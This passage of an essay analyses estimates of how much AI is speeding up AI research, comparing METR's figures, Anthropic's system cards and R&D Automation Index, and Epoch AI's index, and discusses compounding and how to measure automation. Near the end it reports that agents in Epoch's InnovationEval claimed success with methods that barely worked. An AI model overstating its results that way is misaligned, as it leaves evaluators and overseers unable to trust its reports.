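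That agreement is weak support for either number. METR's range implies anything from 2.6 to 25 times the labour, so most poll results would have seemed to fit. The answer also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which nobody has measured well. At 2, the labour needed for a threefold improvement in methods falls from nine times to about six. At 0.5, no amount of labour is enough, because a fixed amount of computing limits the gain to a factor of two. Cotra's argument does show that a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right.

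### Why the estimates differ

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a technical report on testing and risks. thezvi quotes acceleration estimates from two of Anthropic's cards, the September card for Opus 5.5 and the card for Haiku 5.5. The table shows them alongside METR's estimates and the public trend on Epoch AI's index.

| Source of estimate | Models included | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
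| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's, without the newest internal ones | 1.7 |
| METR | Anthropic's, with the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
| METR | All developers' | 1.4 |
| Epoch's index | Leading public models | About 1 |

The last figure is a rough calculation. Epoch AI put the pace of the leading models after April 2024 at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which is about the same pace. Epoch found an acceleration among public models, but dated it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the baseline already includes most of that acceleration.

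The figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR had scores for newer models. It followed the same company and used the same kind of index. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

The 1.9 and 1.4 figures differ mainly because the first describes one company and the second describes the industry. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 would come from an error in the baseline.

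The public trend could be steady even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. Suppose the leading models gain 15 points a year throughout, while Anthropic's models gain 8 points a year at first and 15 later. Anthropic would then have almost doubled its pace by catching up with the industry's. METR's warning that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow fits this explanation. Another possibility is that Anthropic's best models are ahead of any in the public index. If so, the index should rise above its trend when Anthropic releases them or similar models. If it doesn't, catching up becomes the better explanation.

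### A single jump or a rising rate

A faster year doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change of pace. Much of Anthropic's measured gain came with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the size of that jump. If a company makes eight months of progress in two and keeps its normal pace for the other ten, it makes 18 months of progress in a year, or 1.5 times the usual amount. It could then return to its normal pace the next year.

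The essay suggests that Mythos may have used more training compute than the usual trend, since it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress might slow again once compute growth returned to its trend. The essay also warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index scores higher than Epoch's independent ones. METR later confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, and the scores of the newer internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a temporary jump. But three new models in a few months are limited evidence for a trend.

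Ramez Naam objects that the rate has not kept rising. If AI is speeding up its own development, better models should make research faster, which should produce better models sooner, so the rate should keep going up. METR's 1.9 compares the average rates in two periods, so it is consistent both with a rate that doubled once in late 2025 and stayed there and with one that has climbed all year. The published estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, but this doesn't show which happened, because each estimate also draws on data about earlier months.

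OpenAI's data don't resolve this either. Its agents' success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, but two estimates give only an average pace. At least one more estimate is needed to show that the pace changed. Epoch's public index, which has a longer record, supports Naam so far. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the process is already self-reinforcing, but it doesn't rule out that the process will become so.

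Cotra is more worried about what happens if the acceleration compounds. This would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year, according to what she calls a naive extrapolation. For example, suppose a year's worth of progress at the old rate now takes 6 months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before: 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 months, however many years' worth we add. If the acceleration doesn't compound and each year's worth takes 6 months, ten years' worth takes five years.

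Progress compounds only if each step makes the next one faster, despite harder problems and limited computing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in methods, computing or data over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. METR was also told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Contributions AI makes entirely on its own, which would matter most for compounding, were still at an early stage.

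Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors the models share could affect the result.

Even if the 26% figure is correct, it doesn't imply that research has become much faster. If it refers to working time, and the work that Claude leads took no time at all, people would still have to do the other 74%, so handing this work to Claude could speed up research by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any further speed-up would have to come from help with the work that people lead.

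thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the scale. Taking February's share as 1%, the gain was 25 percentage points in six months. Another 25 points every six months would take the share to 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August 2027. But the odds that Claude led a piece of work rose about 35-fold, and another 35-fold rise would take the share to 92% by February 2027. Both calculations continue the same two data points.

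### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not see the unredacted report. METR judges that progress is "around twice" the earlier rate and that AI is probably the main cause, which supports her conclusion. The words "expects" and "plausibly" strengthen her case further, because Anthropic would not need to prove either condition.

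There are three possible objections to this conclusion. Overall capabilities might not have improved as quickly as performance on well-specified tasks. METR's baseline might be slower than the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained earlier. The index estimate of 1.9 is also below two, but this is the least important objection because the interval extends well to either side. The first two objections concern what Anthropic's policy means, so measuring the existing index further would not answer them.

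Cotra's reading is reasonable and probably suits an early warning better than waiting for proof. But the public evidence can't establish that the threshold has been crossed, partly because the most important evidence is private and partly because the definition doesn't specify the scale or the baseline. Anthropic could remove much of that ambiguity by naming the index, the baseline dates and the models in advance.

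### Time to a fixed level

The counterfactual speed-up, used earlier for a single research project, avoids some of these difficulties when applied to a fixed level of performance, such as passing a certain set of tests. If a company reaches that level in 9 months and would have needed 15 without AI, the speed-up is 1.67. Like other comparisons of time, this needs only an ordinal scale. An unusually slow baseline period can't inflate the result, because the company is compared with itself over the same period. The measure also isolates AI's contribution, which the historical comparison does not.

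The speed-up still depends on which level we choose. Suppose AI has no effect for 6 months and then doubles the pace of progress. A level that would take 6 months to reach without AI also takes 6 months with it, so the speed-up is 1. A level that would take 12 months takes 9, a speed-up of 1.33, and one that would take 24 months takes 15, a speed-up of 1.6.

"Without AI" also needs a definition. It could mean that researchers lose all AI tools overnight, that they keep the tools of October 2025, or that the company never had AI tools and hired more people instead. The first definition would probably give the largest estimate of the speed-up, because it includes the time researchers would lose relearning old habits. For a policy about acceleration, it may be most useful to compare against researchers who keep the tools of a stated date, since this shows what newer models have added.

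The main difficulty is that nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without Claude. Anthropic could randomly assign some teams to use older models for a few months and time how long they took to reach set results. But teams share code and discoveries, so those using older models would benefit from the others' work. Researchers might also refuse to take part or save the tasks best suited to AI for later, as developers in METR's study did. A company also has too few teams, and trains too few leading models, to measure the effect on a whole new generation of models this way.

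A company could also ask its researchers to forecast, before each new model arrives, when they would reach a given level using only the existing tools. Recording the forecasts in advance would at least prevent people from adjusting them to fit the outcome. The forecasts could still be wrong, and nobody could check them, because the company would go on to use the new model.

METR's figures imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a rough estimate of the same quantity. The 1.7 equals the ratio of times only if both rates of progress stay constant. The cleaner definition therefore specifies more precisely what METR was trying to estimate, but the 80% is no easier to verify.

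### Tracking automation task by task

Epoch AI has proposed tracking automation task by task rather than with one number. An evaluator would list the tasks that make up AI research and record which of them AI can do. People could check each entry, and the entries would not need a common scale. For example, OpenAI's agents are much closer to automating the monitoring of training runs than the launching of them. Separate entries would show this difference, while an average would hide it.

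The list has to specify what counts as success, how much help the agent gets and who checks the result. Epoch did this on a small scale in a trial with tasks from its own work. A list for AI research would need harder judgements, such as whether an agent had chosen a worthwhile experiment. In Epoch's InnovationEval, agents reported success with methods that barely worked, which suggests that evaluators can't rely on the agents' own accounts.

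The number of automated tasks also doesn't determine how fast research goes. As in the 100-day project, the work that AI can't do limits the overall gain, so an evaluator would have to record how long each task takes and update those times as people move to the remaining work. A list drawn up in 2025 would also leave out tasks that will appear later, such as checking what hundreds of agents have produced.
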